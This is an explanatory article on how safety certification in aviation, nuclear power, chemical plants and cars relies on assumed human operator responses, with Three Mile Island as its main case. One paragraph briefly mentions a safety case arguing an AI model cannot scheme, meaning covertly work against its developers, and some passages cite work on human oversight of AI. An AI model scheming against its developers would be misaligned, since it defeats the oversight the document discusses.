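# Accidents where certification assumed unrealistic human operator responses

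## How a safety approval comes to depend on a person

Equipment in aircraft, reactors and automated cars sometimes fails, and designers cannot design out every harmful consequence. For the rest, they often rely on a human backstop, a person who is there to detect the failure and prevent the harm. The safety assessment then includes a response assumption, which states what that person will do after a failure and how fast.

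Autopilot approval depends on an assumption about how quickly pilots react. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs in the United States, and its *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014) describes how to test an autopilot that goes wrong. The test team introduces a fault. In cruise, the pilot waits three seconds after recognizing it before starting to recover. The wait is one second on approach to landing, and there is none in the final moments before touchdown. The design passes if the pilot can then return the aircraft to normal flight without dangerous maneuvers. The wait represents an ordinary pilot's reaction time on an ordinary day. The underlying regulation, *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal rules, "assumes that the pilot begins corrective action within a reasonable period of time".

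The FAA's 1968 circular *Automatic Pilot System Approval* justified the three-second delay on the grounds that earlier approval programs had accepted it and that operating procedures required at least one pilot to monitor the aircraft and autopilot at all times. The circular cited no measurements of pilots. The delay also begins only once the pilot recognizes the problem. The FAA's 2014 guidance acknowledges that a slow sideways drift in cruise may go unrecognized for a significant period, which the three seconds do not cover.

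### Hazard classes and credit for the crew

Certification is a regulator's formal finding that a design meets the safety rules. For large airliners the central rule ties frequency to severity: the worse the effect of a failure, the rarer it has to be. Engineers therefore give each possible failure a severity grade, its hazard classification. In the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the current guidance on this rule, the grades that carry a frequency limit are these:

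| Class | Typical effect | Highest allowed rate, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly more work or thinner safety margins, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to work accurately, or a few serious or fatal injuries | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1 billion |

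The one-in-a-billion figure originated with Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened roughly once per million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so they set a ceiling of one per ten million hours for all such faults together. They later assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and divided the ceiling equally among them, or one per billion hours each. Regulators also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

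The severity rating of a malfunction depends partly on how the assessment assumes the crew will respond. A malfunction that would destroy the aircraft if nobody reacted may count as major if the assessment assumes the pilots will react promptly. The lower rating allows the malfunction to occur 10,000 times as often and removes the ban on a single fault being enough to cause it. An assumption about pilots can therefore affect how many sensors an aircraft must carry. The best-known case is the Boeing 737 MAX, which regulators certified on an assumed pilot reaction.

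In a safety assessment, *credit* is the reduction in estimated risk allowed for a safeguard. The FAA lets a manufacturer take credit for crew action if the action needs no exceptional skill or strength and does not endanger the crew's other safety tasks. It also considers it currently infeasible to assign a probability to crew error. If the crew can recognize the indications and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may treat the corrective action as completed satisfactorily. The FAA tells manufacturers to consult pilots and human factors specialists, and to consider what happens if the crew does nothing or does the wrong thing. But once the crew's response is judged acceptable, the calculation treats the crew's success as certain.

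Outside this kind of rule-by-rule approval, a developer may write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases can also include assumptions about how people will respond. Google DeepMind wrote one arguing that an AI model was incapable of scheming, or covertly working against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticized it for, among other things, not adequately specifying what the human oversight consisted of in practice.

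### Five steps that must all succeed

"The pilot will respond" sounds like one event. It is at least five, in order:

1. The cue appears: a light, a sound, a number on a screen, a lurch of the aircraft.
2. The person notices it.
3. The person diagnoses the failure behind it.
4. The person chooses the right action.
5. The person completes that action before harm becomes unavoidable.

The whole response fails if any step fails, so modest weaknesses add up quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of five steps succeeds 95 percent of the time once the one before it has succeeded. The full response then succeeds about 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵), and the person fails to prevent the harm in nearly one case out of four. For the full response to fail only once in a thousand tries, each step could fail no more than about once in five thousand.

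Official checklists cover these steps unevenly. The FAA has manufacturers verify that the indication appears, that the crew will recognize it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act successfully and in time, but it has no separate check for diagnosing the fault or choosing a response. This gap matters a great deal when different faults produce similar alarms but call for different actions. It matters little for a runaway autopilot, because the remedy is nearly always to disconnect or overpower it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists similar conditions for people who supervise AI. Catching an error depends on how detectable it is, whether the overseer can identify it, and whether the available interventions work.

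The five steps together yield one number, the probability that the person fails, and that number goes into a simple formula:

harm rate = failure rate × probability that the person fails to stop the harm

If a hypothetical system fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours and its operator misses one failure in 1,000, harm occurs once in 100 million hours. If the operator misses one in two, harm occurs once in 200,000 hours. A fleet that runs a million hours a year would have one accident a century in the first case and five a year in the second, with identical equipment. The manufacturer would have to make the equipment 500 times more reliable to restore the lower accident rate through engineering alone.

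The probability in the formula is the chance that the person fails *given that this failure has just happened*. An operator's everyday error rate can be a poor estimate of it, because the fault that disables the machine may also corrupt the instruments or set off many alarms at once. The same problem arises whenever two safeguards check each other. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a person who spots 80 percent of hazards working with an AI assistant that spots 70 percent. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same 6 percent of hazards (0.2 × 0.3). If the assistant misses every hazard the person misses, the figure is 20 percent, the same as for the person working alone.

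### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation of why trained operators do badly when they have to take over from a machine. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, drew mainly on chemical and other process plants. She argued that designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can. They leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, plus the job of watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Operators therefore face the rare, hard cases, and Bainbridge's central point is that automation also takes away what they would need to handle them.

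Operators who mostly monitor lose their manual skill first. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects. That timing fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may in effect be a novice again in an emergency. Such an operator also has trouble telling whether an odd reading means that the plant is faulty or that the last correction was clumsy. Since operators take over mostly when something is already wrong, they need more skill and a lighter workload than average.

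Operators' knowledge of the plant also decays, because people more easily recall what they use often, and they learn a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge worried that automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time and has to act on very little information.

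A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to check that it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator cannot follow the computer's decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the company chose the computer because human judgment was inadequate, that judgment is a weak check on the computer.

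In the formula, better automation lowers the failure rate but, if Bainbridge is right, raises the probability that the person fails when called upon. Whether harm rises or falls depends on the size of each change. Suppose a new controller fails a tenth as often as the old one. If operators used to miss one failure in ten and now miss one in two, harm still falls by half. If they used to miss one in 1,000 and now miss one in two, harm rises fiftyfold. The paper therefore undermines the practice of assuming that operators will be as reliable with a new, more automated system as they were with the old one. But Bainbridge did not measure the failure rate or the probability of operator error, and nothing in the paper implies that automation makes systems less safe overall.

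Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reassessed the argument using case studies from three fields and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks with little human direction. They contend that long use of such systems wears down the abilities people need to oversee them. This is a position paper, and its direct evidence on agents is still early.

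### Vigilance decrement and complacency

Two well-studied effects make operators less likely to notice a problem than designers tend to expect. The first is the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch. Its study began in 1943, when British authorities commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators on aircraft were missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. *Beyond detection rate* describes Mackworth's laboratory version, in which people watched a clock hand for occasional irregular movements and caught fewer of them as time passed.

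Bainbridge concluded from this work that nobody can watch a nearly eventless display effectively for more than about half an hour. That claim is stronger than the basic finding, which is that the chance of detecting a signal declines over time, with no fixed point at which watching stops working. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review 75 years of research in *The vigilance decrement* and explain that detection may decline because a tired watcher becomes less able to tell a signal from the background, or because the watcher demands more evidence before reporting one. A clearer signal helps with the first problem, but a watcher who has stopped expecting anything to happen may need a different remedy.

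Automation complacency is reduced checking by a person who supervises a system that usually works. It develops through experience with the machine and competition for attention, whereas the vigilance decrement grows with time on watch. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, reports that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Experts show it as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it. The word misleadingly suggests laziness. Someone with other work waiting has good reason to look less often at a machine that has been right the last thousand times, so an assessor should expect complacency.

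### Three ways a response assumption fails

Sometimes the cue would be enough for anyone who looked, but the operator's attention has drifted or gone to another task. Instructions to pay attention do little to prevent this. Bainbridge mentions the old practice of making operators keep a written log of readings, and observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

In other accidents, an alert operator confidently does the wrong thing because the display is wrong, gives no warning, or fits a more familiar fault. Automation can also mislead operators when every instrument works, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault holds the readings steady until the fault is beyond control. Assessments can miss these problems because they tend to examine the warning and the response separately. Under FAA guidance, manufacturers checking whether a crew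 will respond may assume that the indicating equipment works, and they analyze the loss of a warning as a separate failure.

An operator who understands the fault may still have too little time to respond. They must notice, diagnose, decide and act before harm becomes unavoidable. If an aircraft is beyond recovery ten seconds after a fault, and the pilot needs eight seconds to recognize the fault and three more to react, the response comes one second too late. Simulator studies can measure how long people take, and an assessor can compare the result with the time available. Bainbridge concluded that manual shutdown is acceptable where the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. With somewhat less time, practising the responses on a realistic simulator may give the operator some margin. For failures that develop within seconds and without warning,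 Bainbridge held that the plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the expense, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

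## How engineers put a number on a human response

Unlike the FAA, engineers in nuclear power, chemical processing and car making assign numbers to human responses. They usually do this with lookup tables and categories, before anyone has run the finished plant or driven the finished car.

### Reactor crews and the diagnosis curve

Nuclear engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate how often people will fail at tasks that a plant's safety depends on. The classic manual is Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, known as THERP, for Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Alan Swain and colleagues wrote it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the early 1980s. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course they taught for the NRC, say that THERP has historically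 been the most widely used method and that it performs at least as well as any other in validation.

An analyst using THERP breaks a response into small steps, such as reading a meter or closing a valve, and looks up a typical error probability for each. The analyst then raises that probability by as much as tenfold for stress or inexperience, and adjusts it again where one mistake makes the next more likely. Finally, the analyst adds up the probabilities of all the ways the sequence can go wrong to get the chance that the whole response fails.

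For diagnosis, THERP has a separate curve based on time. The longer the crew has had since a clear sign of trouble, the lower the estimated chance that nobody in the control room has understood it:

| Minutes since the first clear sign | Estimated chance that the crew has not diagnosed the event |
|---|---|
| 1 | certain |
| 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 20 | 1 in 100 |
| 30 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60 | 1 in 10,000 |
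| 1,500 (about a day) | 1 in 100,000 |

These are median estimates for a whole control-room team facing a single abnormal event, and the uncertainty is wide. At 30 minutes, the range is about one in 10,000 to one in 100.

Suppose a plant has 35 minutes between the first alarm and damage, and the valve changes take 5 minutes. That leaves 30 minutes for diagnosis, with a failure chance of 0.001. If the crew also has a 0.002 chance of making a mistake with the valves, the response fails about three times in 1,000. Now suppose the valves are farther away and the job takes 15 minutes. Only 20 minutes remain for diagnosis, so its failure chance rises to 0.01, and the calculated failure rate for the whole response quadruples to 12 in 1,000.

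Kelly and Boring also teach SPAR-H, a shorter method whose values derive from THERP. It starts from a failure chance of one in 100 for diagnosis and one in 1,000 for carrying out an action. The analyst multiplies these by factors for eight conditions, including time, stress, training and the quality of the displays. Barely adequate time for a diagnosis multiplies its failure chance by 10, while very generous time divides it by 100. Missing or misleading displays multiply it by 50. The same crew's estimated chance of failing a diagnosis can therefore be one in 10,000 or one in two, depending on how the analyst rates the conditions.

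Both methods also allow for shared misunderstandings, which are likely when two members of one crew act close together in time. For "high dependence", SPAR-H calculates the second operator's chance of failing after the first has failed as (1 + P)/2, where P is the second operator's chance of failing independently. If each operator alone misses a fault one time in 100, the second misses it 50.5 percent of the time once the first has. Both then miss it about once in 200 times, rather than once in 10,000 if their failures were independent.

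The probabilities in THERP come from work in reactor control rooms, bomb building and chemical processing, supplemented by expert estimates. The measurements are sparse, many date from the 1960s, and most come from outside the nuclear industry.

### No credit in the first half hour

Nuclear regulators also apply a simpler rule. In *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), its guidance for inspectors, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects automatic systems to handle fast-developing faults without human help for about 30 minutes. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example of a minimum time for control-room actions, and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere on the site.

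Suppose a plant's operators could realistically be ready to act 12 minutes after an alarm, the action takes 10 minutes, and cooling must be running by minute 35. They would finish at minute 22. Under the rule, however, the designer cannot assume in the safety case that they start before minute 30, which puts the finish at minute 40, five minutes too late. The designer must then automate the action or justify an exception.

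ONR acknowledges that the 30-minute rule is not based on a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The premise is that people are most likely to err just after an emergency begins, when many alarms are sounding and nobody yet fully understands the situation. The rule is meant to make designers install automatic systems with enough capacity to cover that period. ONR is willing to relax it where the response is trivial, as for a crane driver who stops the crane whatever the fault.

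The rule applies to the cautious part of a safety case, which checks that the plant survives the faults it was designed for. The probabilistic risk assessment of the same plant uses best estimates and may count the action as finished at minute 22. The same operators can therefore receive no credit in one analysis and substantial credit in the other. ONR also warns its inspectors that available time is never the only influence on operators and may not be the main one.

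### Predictions against simulator crews

NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* describes an unusually direct test of these estimates. Fourteen licensed crews worked through emergencies in a full-scope reactor simulator at Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts, using methods that included THERP and SPAR-H, predicted how likely crews were to fail at particular tasks. The crews did not know the scenarios beforehand, and the staff who scored the crews' performance did not know the predictions.

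Each crew faced two kinds of accident, each in a plain and a complicated version. In one, a tube burst in a steam generator, and the crew had to work out which generator was leaking and isolate it. All 14 crews did this in the plain version. In the complicated version, the radiation readings that normally help locate the leak had failed, and 7 of the 14 crews did not complete the task.

In the other complicated accident, the steam generators were losing their water supply and two of three water-level indications were wrong. Crews who recognized the need for emergency cooling had enough time to start it. Some crews watched the level trends but did not stop to analyze them because they were absorbed in the procedure for restoring the water supply. This is a problem for any curve in which the chance of failure falls with time, because ten more minutes may do little to help a crew with misleading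 instruments.

The analysts' estimates for the same task varied widely from method to method, and some were too optimistic about the hardest tasks. Some analysts had left out diagnosis, while others had correctly listed what would make a task difficult but had not accounted for it in their estimates. Many applications also put the tasks in the wrong order of difficulty. No method was consistently cautious, although regulators often assume that a particular method is and use it to screen out minor risks. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a later conference paper, reports that the results differed by a factor of nearly 1,000.

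Analysts were also too pessimistic in some of their estimates. Every crew that failed to start emergency cooling before the steam generators ran dry did start it before the core would have been damaged. Most analysis teams had used THERP's dependence rules, under which one failure makes the next more likely. Those rules made too little allowance for the new information a crew gets as the plant's condition worsens.

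With only 14 crews, the experiment could check high estimates of the failure rate much better than low ones, which give operators the most credit. If half the crews fail, an estimate of one in 1,000 is clearly wrong, but if all 14 succeed, the result cannot distinguish a rate of one in 100 from one in 10,000.

*Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a second experiment, run on a simulator at a US plant to confirm and extend the first. The NRC reports significant agreement between the conclusions of the two. The NRC has also developed a newer method, IDHEAS, partly to reduce the differences between analysts, and NRC staff searched the research literature for human error data to support it.

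### Ten times safer with an alarm

Chemical and oil companies often use a coarser method called layer of protection analysis. Bridges and Clark (2011) describe it as a simplified assessment that estimates risk to within an order of magnitude. The analyst starts with how often something goes wrong and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each independent safeguard fails. An operator who responds to an alarm can count as one of those safeguards. Analysts usually credit the operator with a tenfold reduction in risk, which assumes that the operator succeeds nine times in ten.

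Suppose the cooling of a chemical vessel fails once in ten years, the relief valve fails one time in 100, and the company tolerates one explosion in 10,000 years. Without an operator, the estimate is one explosion in 1,000 years (0.1 × 0.01 per year). The alarm credit, which assumes operators prevent nine in ten of these explosions, lowers the estimate to one in 10,000 years, and the design passes. If operators prevent only half, the rate is one in 2,000 years, five times what the company tolerates.

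The credit applies only if the alarm is independent of whatever caused the problem and the operator has enough time and knows what to do. If the sensor that misled the cooling controller also drives the alarm, no warning comes and the credit should be zero. Logerot, in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether plants do enough to ensure the 90 percent, and points out that the instrument has to work and the alarm has to sound. The industry's main guidebooks set criteria for human safeguards, but according to *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2026), they do not explain how to decide whether a plant should rely on one. The assessment team has to make that decision. Stack and Delanoy, in *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, report from Dow Chemical that such teams often find it hard to tell whether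 the credit is appropriate.

In Britain, a company that claims an alarm reduces risk by more than a factor of ten must meet stricter requirements. The Health and Safety Executive's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classes such an alarm as a safety instrumented system, a category that also covers automatic shutdown equipment. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) found that some firms allowed alarms no credit, while others allowed a factor of up to 100. With the same vessel, alarm and operator as in the example above, the strictest firm would have to add another safeguard, while the most generous would calculate a risk ten times lower than it needed.

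### How many drivers could cope

Carmakers use ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. Engineers rate each dangerous malfunction on three scales: severity (how bad the injuries could be), exposure (how commonly the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter), and controllability (how readily the driver or other people on the road could avoid harm). A table converts the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D. Level D has the strictest design requirements.

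For a malfunction with the highest severity and exposure ratings, controllability alone decides the level:

| Controllability class | Drivers or other road users usually able to avoid harm | Level required |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | 99 percent or more | B |
| C2, normally controllable | 90 percent or more | C |
| C3, difficult to control | fewer than 90 percent | D |

NHTSA, the US road safety agency, has had the hazards of automated lane centering analyzed under the standard. A malfunction could make the system suddenly steer toward the next lane at highway speed. The crash could kill, and highway driving is common, so severity and exposure both get the top rating. If the engineers expect many drivers to have their hands off the wheel and react late, they choose C3 and have to build to level D. If they expect almost everyone to be holding the wheel and to correct the car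 at once, they choose C1, and level B is enough. Their assumption about drivers alone therefore determines whether the system needs the more complex verification that, according to EE World's *What are ASILs and how do they work*, applies to levels C and D.

Evidence for the chosen class can be thin. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018) calls controllability the critical factor in the rating and notes that the standard's examples don't make clear how to build the evidence for a class. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* concludes that the ratings require many assumptions. The wording is also loose. The 90 percent in class C2 refers to people "usually able to avoid harm", not to the share of malfunctions that end harmlessly. A class that was right at first can also become too generous within a year because of automation complacency.

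### Data, judgment and convention

THERP has the strongest basis in data, though the data are old and experts filled the gaps. The 30-minute rule, the tenfold alarm credit, the 90 and 99 percent thresholds and aviation's three-second delay are conventions rather than measurements, but they may still be sensible. The 30-minute rule errs toward caution because it withholds credit that operators might deserve. The alarm credit is riskier because it assumes a 90 percent success rate for operators who may never have been tested. In ISO 26262, engineers also have to judge which class a malfunction belongs in, and that choice can matter more than where the thresholds lie.

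Defenders of these methods can fairly reply that an assessment without a human failure probability still has to treat operators as always succeeding or always failing, and both assumptions are usually further from the truth than a rough estimate. Numbers also let engineers compare designs and find the human actions that affect risk most. Kelly and Boring teach analysts to start by giving an action a failure probability of, say, one in two. If the plant's total risk hardly changes, that action doesn't need a better estimate.

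That defense works best when analysts treat the estimate as rough, but Kelly and Boring warn that regulators are tempted to push human error probabilities down toward those of hardware. They consider this unrealistic and put ordinary human performance at one error in 100 to one in 1,000. The Halden results also weaken the fallback argument that the estimates at least rank tasks correctly, because many of the estimates did not.

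A single figure may also not show what the analyst assumed about the instruments. An analyst who foresaw the failed radiation readings at Halden and applied SPAR-H's factor of 50 for missing or misleading displays would have predicted that half the crews would fail to diagnose the leak, and half did fail the task. An analyst who did not foresee those readings would have started from one in 100, and a reader could not have detected the omission from that number.

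## Three Mile Island: operators who could not see the open valve

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The operators could have stopped the leak with a switch in the control room, and automatic pumps had already started replacing the lost water. But the operators slowed the pumps and did not stop the leak for more than two hours. About half the reactor core melted, though very little radiation reached the public.

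### The parts of the reactor

A pressurized-water reactor heats water in its core and keeps it at about 150 times atmospheric pressure so that it does not boil. Pumps circulate this water through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, the feedwater, into steam that drives the turbine. If the feedwater stops, the reactor's own water can no longer lose its heat this way, so it expands and the pressure rises.

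The pressurizer is a tall tank joined to the reactor's piping. It holds water at the bottom and steam at the top, and the steam cushions changes in pressure. A relief valve at the top opens when pressure gets too high and releases steam into a drain tank. If the relief valve leaks or sticks, operators can close a block valve in the same line. If pressure falls too far, emergency cooling pumps start automatically and force water into the reactor.

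The damaged reactor had no gauge for the water level around the core. Operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer, reasoning that if the water in that tank was high, everything below it must be full. This inference holds only while no other part of the system contains steam.

### Two hours and twenty-two minutes

Shortly after 4 a.m., while workers were trying to clear a blockage in the water-purifying equipment, the feedwater pumps stopped and the turbine shut down. Pressure rose, and the relief valve opened three seconds later, as it should have. At eight seconds the reactor shut itself down. At 13 seconds pressure had fallen far enough for the control system to cut the power holding the valve open. A light on the control panel went out, but the valve had stuck open.

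The valve's indicator light tracked the electric power to its opening mechanism, so the light went dark when the command to open ended, whether or not the valve had closed. The operators took the dark light to mean that it had. The panel had no indicator for the valve until Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, added the light after the same valve failed open during testing a year before the accident.

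Backup feedwater pumps started automatically, but someone had left their downstream valves shut after a test two days before. An operator discovered this eight minutes into the accident and opened the valves. Investigators concluded that the delay made little difference to the damage but drew the crew's attention away from the leak.

Two minutes into the accident, low pressure triggered the emergency cooling pumps. The low pressure suggested a leak, but the gauge showed the pressurizer level rising, even though the system as a whole was losing water. The leak was at the top of the pressurizer, so as steam escaped, water from the reactor flowed up to replace it. As pressure kept falling, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed more water into the pressurizer.

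The operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, or "go solid" in plant jargon. A full pressurizer has no steam cushion, so a small change in temperature can cause a pressure surge big enough to damage pipes. About four and a half minutes into the accident, they turned off one emergency pump and cut back the flow from the other. Edward Frederick, one of the operators, later testified that the fast-rising water level had convinced him the pumps were adding too much.

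Other readings gave evidence of the leak. The reactor's water was at roughly 306°C that morning, and water at that temperature boils once its pressure drops below about 92 atmospheres. The control room had readings for both temperature and pressure, and within about six minutes they showed that the water had reached its boiling point. From then on, the pressurizer level no longer indicated whether the core was covered. The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, a sign that the valve was open, but that valve or one of its neighbors had been leaking for months and the crew had become used to high readings there. The gauges for the drain tank, which was filling with escaped water, were on the back of the main panel.

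More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages of the accident, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell over two hours behind. Craig Faust, another operator, told investigators that he had wanted to throw away the alarm panel because it gave him nothing useful.

For more than an hour, the main coolant pumps kept the core from overheating by circulating a mixture of water and steam. The mixture made the pumps shake, so to protect them the operators turned off two after about 75 minutes and the other two after about 100. The steam and water then separated, and the top of the core was soon uncovered. At 6:22 a.m. the crew closed the block valve, apparently at the suggestion of a supervisor who had come in for the next shift. That stopped the leak, but nearly another hour passed before anyone restored a strong flow of emergency cooling.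 The diagnosis curve in THERP, published a few years later, puts the chance that a control-room team still does not understand an event after an hour at about 1 in 10,000.

### What designers and regulators had assumed

Before the accident, the NRC's licensing reviews concentrated on the sudden break of the largest pipe in the reactor. Such a break drains the system so fast that only automatic equipment can respond in the first minutes. Small leaks are much more likely, and they develop slowly enough that their outcome can depend on what operators do. The NRC's own *Reactor Safety Study* had concluded in 1975 that small leaks contributed more to the risk of a melted core than large breaks did, but this finding had little effect on the agency's licensing reviews.

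The design assumed that a stuck-open relief valve would be only a nuisance, because an operator would notice it and close the block valve behind it. This assumption mattered in practice, since relief valves had already stuck open nine times at plants designed by Babcock & Wilcox, the company that designed this reactor. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the NRC classed neither valve as safety-related, in each case because the other valve was there, so neither had to meet the strict standards for safety equipment. Nobody had to show that the control panel gave operators the information they needed to recognize a stuck valve.

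The safety analyses also examined whether the emergency pumps would start and deliver enough water, but tacitly assumed that operators would then leave them running. An analyst who asks only whether a person will perform a required action will miss the error of turning off a safeguard that is working.

Training and procedures made that error more likely. Emergency procedures of the time were event-based, so the crew had to decide what had gone wrong before opening the procedure for that event. The leak procedure listed falling pressure together with a falling pressurizer level, which is what a broken pipe usually produces. At Three Mile Island the pressure fell but the level rose, so the crew had written grounds for ruling out a leak. They had not practiced for this combination either. Babcock & Wilcox trained them on a simulator in Virginia, and before the accident the company had not programmed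 it to produce those readings together.

### The same mistake at Davis-Besse

Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, also a Babcock & Wilcox design, had already been through the same sequence on 24 September 1977. The plant lost part of its feedwater, and its relief valve opened and stuck open. The emergency pumps started, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators shut the pumps off. After about 20 minutes they worked out what had happened and closed the block valve. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, so there was little heat to remove and the core was unharmed.

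Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated, but neither told other utilities that the operators had misread the pressurizer. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed emergency cooling analysis at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote to colleagues that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. He urged the company to tell operators to leave the pumps running until they were sure the water was safely below its boiling point. Another department worried that this would make the pressurizer fill completely with water, and referred the question to a third. When the accident happened 13 months after Dunn's warning, the company had still not sent its customers any new instructions.

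Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, analyzed small leaks in Babcock & Wilcox reactors and concluded that the pressurizer level could mislead operators. The company had his analysis by the spring of 1978. An NRC staff member had made a similar point in an internal note that January, but the NRC did not pass it on to utilities. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, pressed for months for a closer look at Davis-Besse, and two of the agency's commissioners finally heard his concerns six days before the accident.

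In Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, one of the Davis-Besse operators recalls hearing the news from Pennsylvania and being unable to stop asking, "Why didn't they know?" The warnings had reached engineers and regulators who could have changed the procedures, but not the people in the control room.

### Operator error or bad design

President Carter appointed a commission chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. In October 1979 it concluded that inappropriate operator action was the main factor that turned a minor incident into a serious accident. If the crew had left the emergency pumps alone, the commission said, the event would have been little more than an inconvenience to the utility. But it traced the operators' actions to poor training, unclear procedures, a badly designed control room and the failure to learn from earlier incidents,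 and said that these deficiencies meant an accident of this kind was bound to happen eventually.

The NRC commissioned its own inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, which reported in January 1980 and put more of the blame on the industry and the NRC itself. It held that the main weaknesses in reactor safety were in management rather than hardware, and that the NRC had all but ignored operator training and human factors (the fit between equipment and the people who use it). Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues studied the control room and the crew's actions for the inquiry in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (1980). They attributed the crew's errors to the equipment, the way it presented information, the procedures and the training, and not to any deficiency in the operators.

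In an earlier report, from August 1979, the NRC's inspection staff were more favorable to the plant. They said that the design and existing procedures would have prevented serious damage if people had let them work as planned. This is the Kemeny commission's point about the pumps, but the staff used it to defend the design. The claim is correct but incomplete, because the plan required operators to keep pumping water into a tank that looked nearly full, contrary to their training.

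Davis-Besse is the best evidence that the accident was not just one crew's lapse. The crews there and at Three Mile Island worked for different utilities, but they had the same kind of plant and the same vendor's guidance, and both cut off emergency cooling for the same reason. The comparison does not fully excuse the Three Mile Island crew, since the Davis-Besse crew found the open valve in 20 minutes. In 1974, when a relief valve stuck open at the Beznau plant in Switzerland, which had a different manufacturer, operators closed the block valve within a few minutes. Operators could therefore recover from a stuck valve, but an assessor could not have counted on them to do so.

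*Three Mile Island* (1980), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, compared eight of the investigations into the accident. Most of them attributed the accident to a combination of equipment failure, inadequate training, poor design and inadequate procedures. GAO added that the NRC had known about many of these deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important.

### Symptom-based procedures and better displays

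Within days of the accident, the NRC told utilities with Babcock & Wilcox reactors not to shut off emergency cooling based on the pressurizer level alone. If the pumps had started automatically, operators generally had to keep them running for at least 20 minutes and until the water was at least 28°C below its boiling point. This was close to what Dunn had proposed. Utilities also had to install indicators that showed whether relief valves were actually open or closed.

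Broader changes followed over several years. In December 1982 the NRC (1982) wrote to every operating plant and license applicant to clarify what it expected. Each plant had to review its control room for design flaws, upgrade its emergency procedures, and install a safety parameter display, which gathers the few readings that best show whether the reactor is safe.

The new procedures were symptom-based, so a crew did not have to identify the fault before acting. The crew checks a short list of critical safety functions, such as whether the core is covered and whether heat is being removed, and restores whichever one is failing. At Three Mile Island, such a procedure would have had the operators compare temperature with pressure, see that the water was boiling and keep the pumps on, even if they never thought of the relief valve. Diagnosis, the third of the five steps in a human response,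 becomes much less critical.

The problem remains because different accidents can look alike. For example, pressure drops after a leak, but also when a broken steam line cools the reactor too quickly. In the second case, too much emergency water can overstress the cold reactor vessel. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a technical report on the industry's drafts, raised this concern about relying on a handful of symptoms and judged the new approach promising only "in theory". The Point Lepreau station in Canada kept both kinds of procedure. *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State*, by Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues, describes how the crew follows an event-specific procedure if it recognizes the cause and a procedure for it exists. A second track covers cases where critical readings are out of range.

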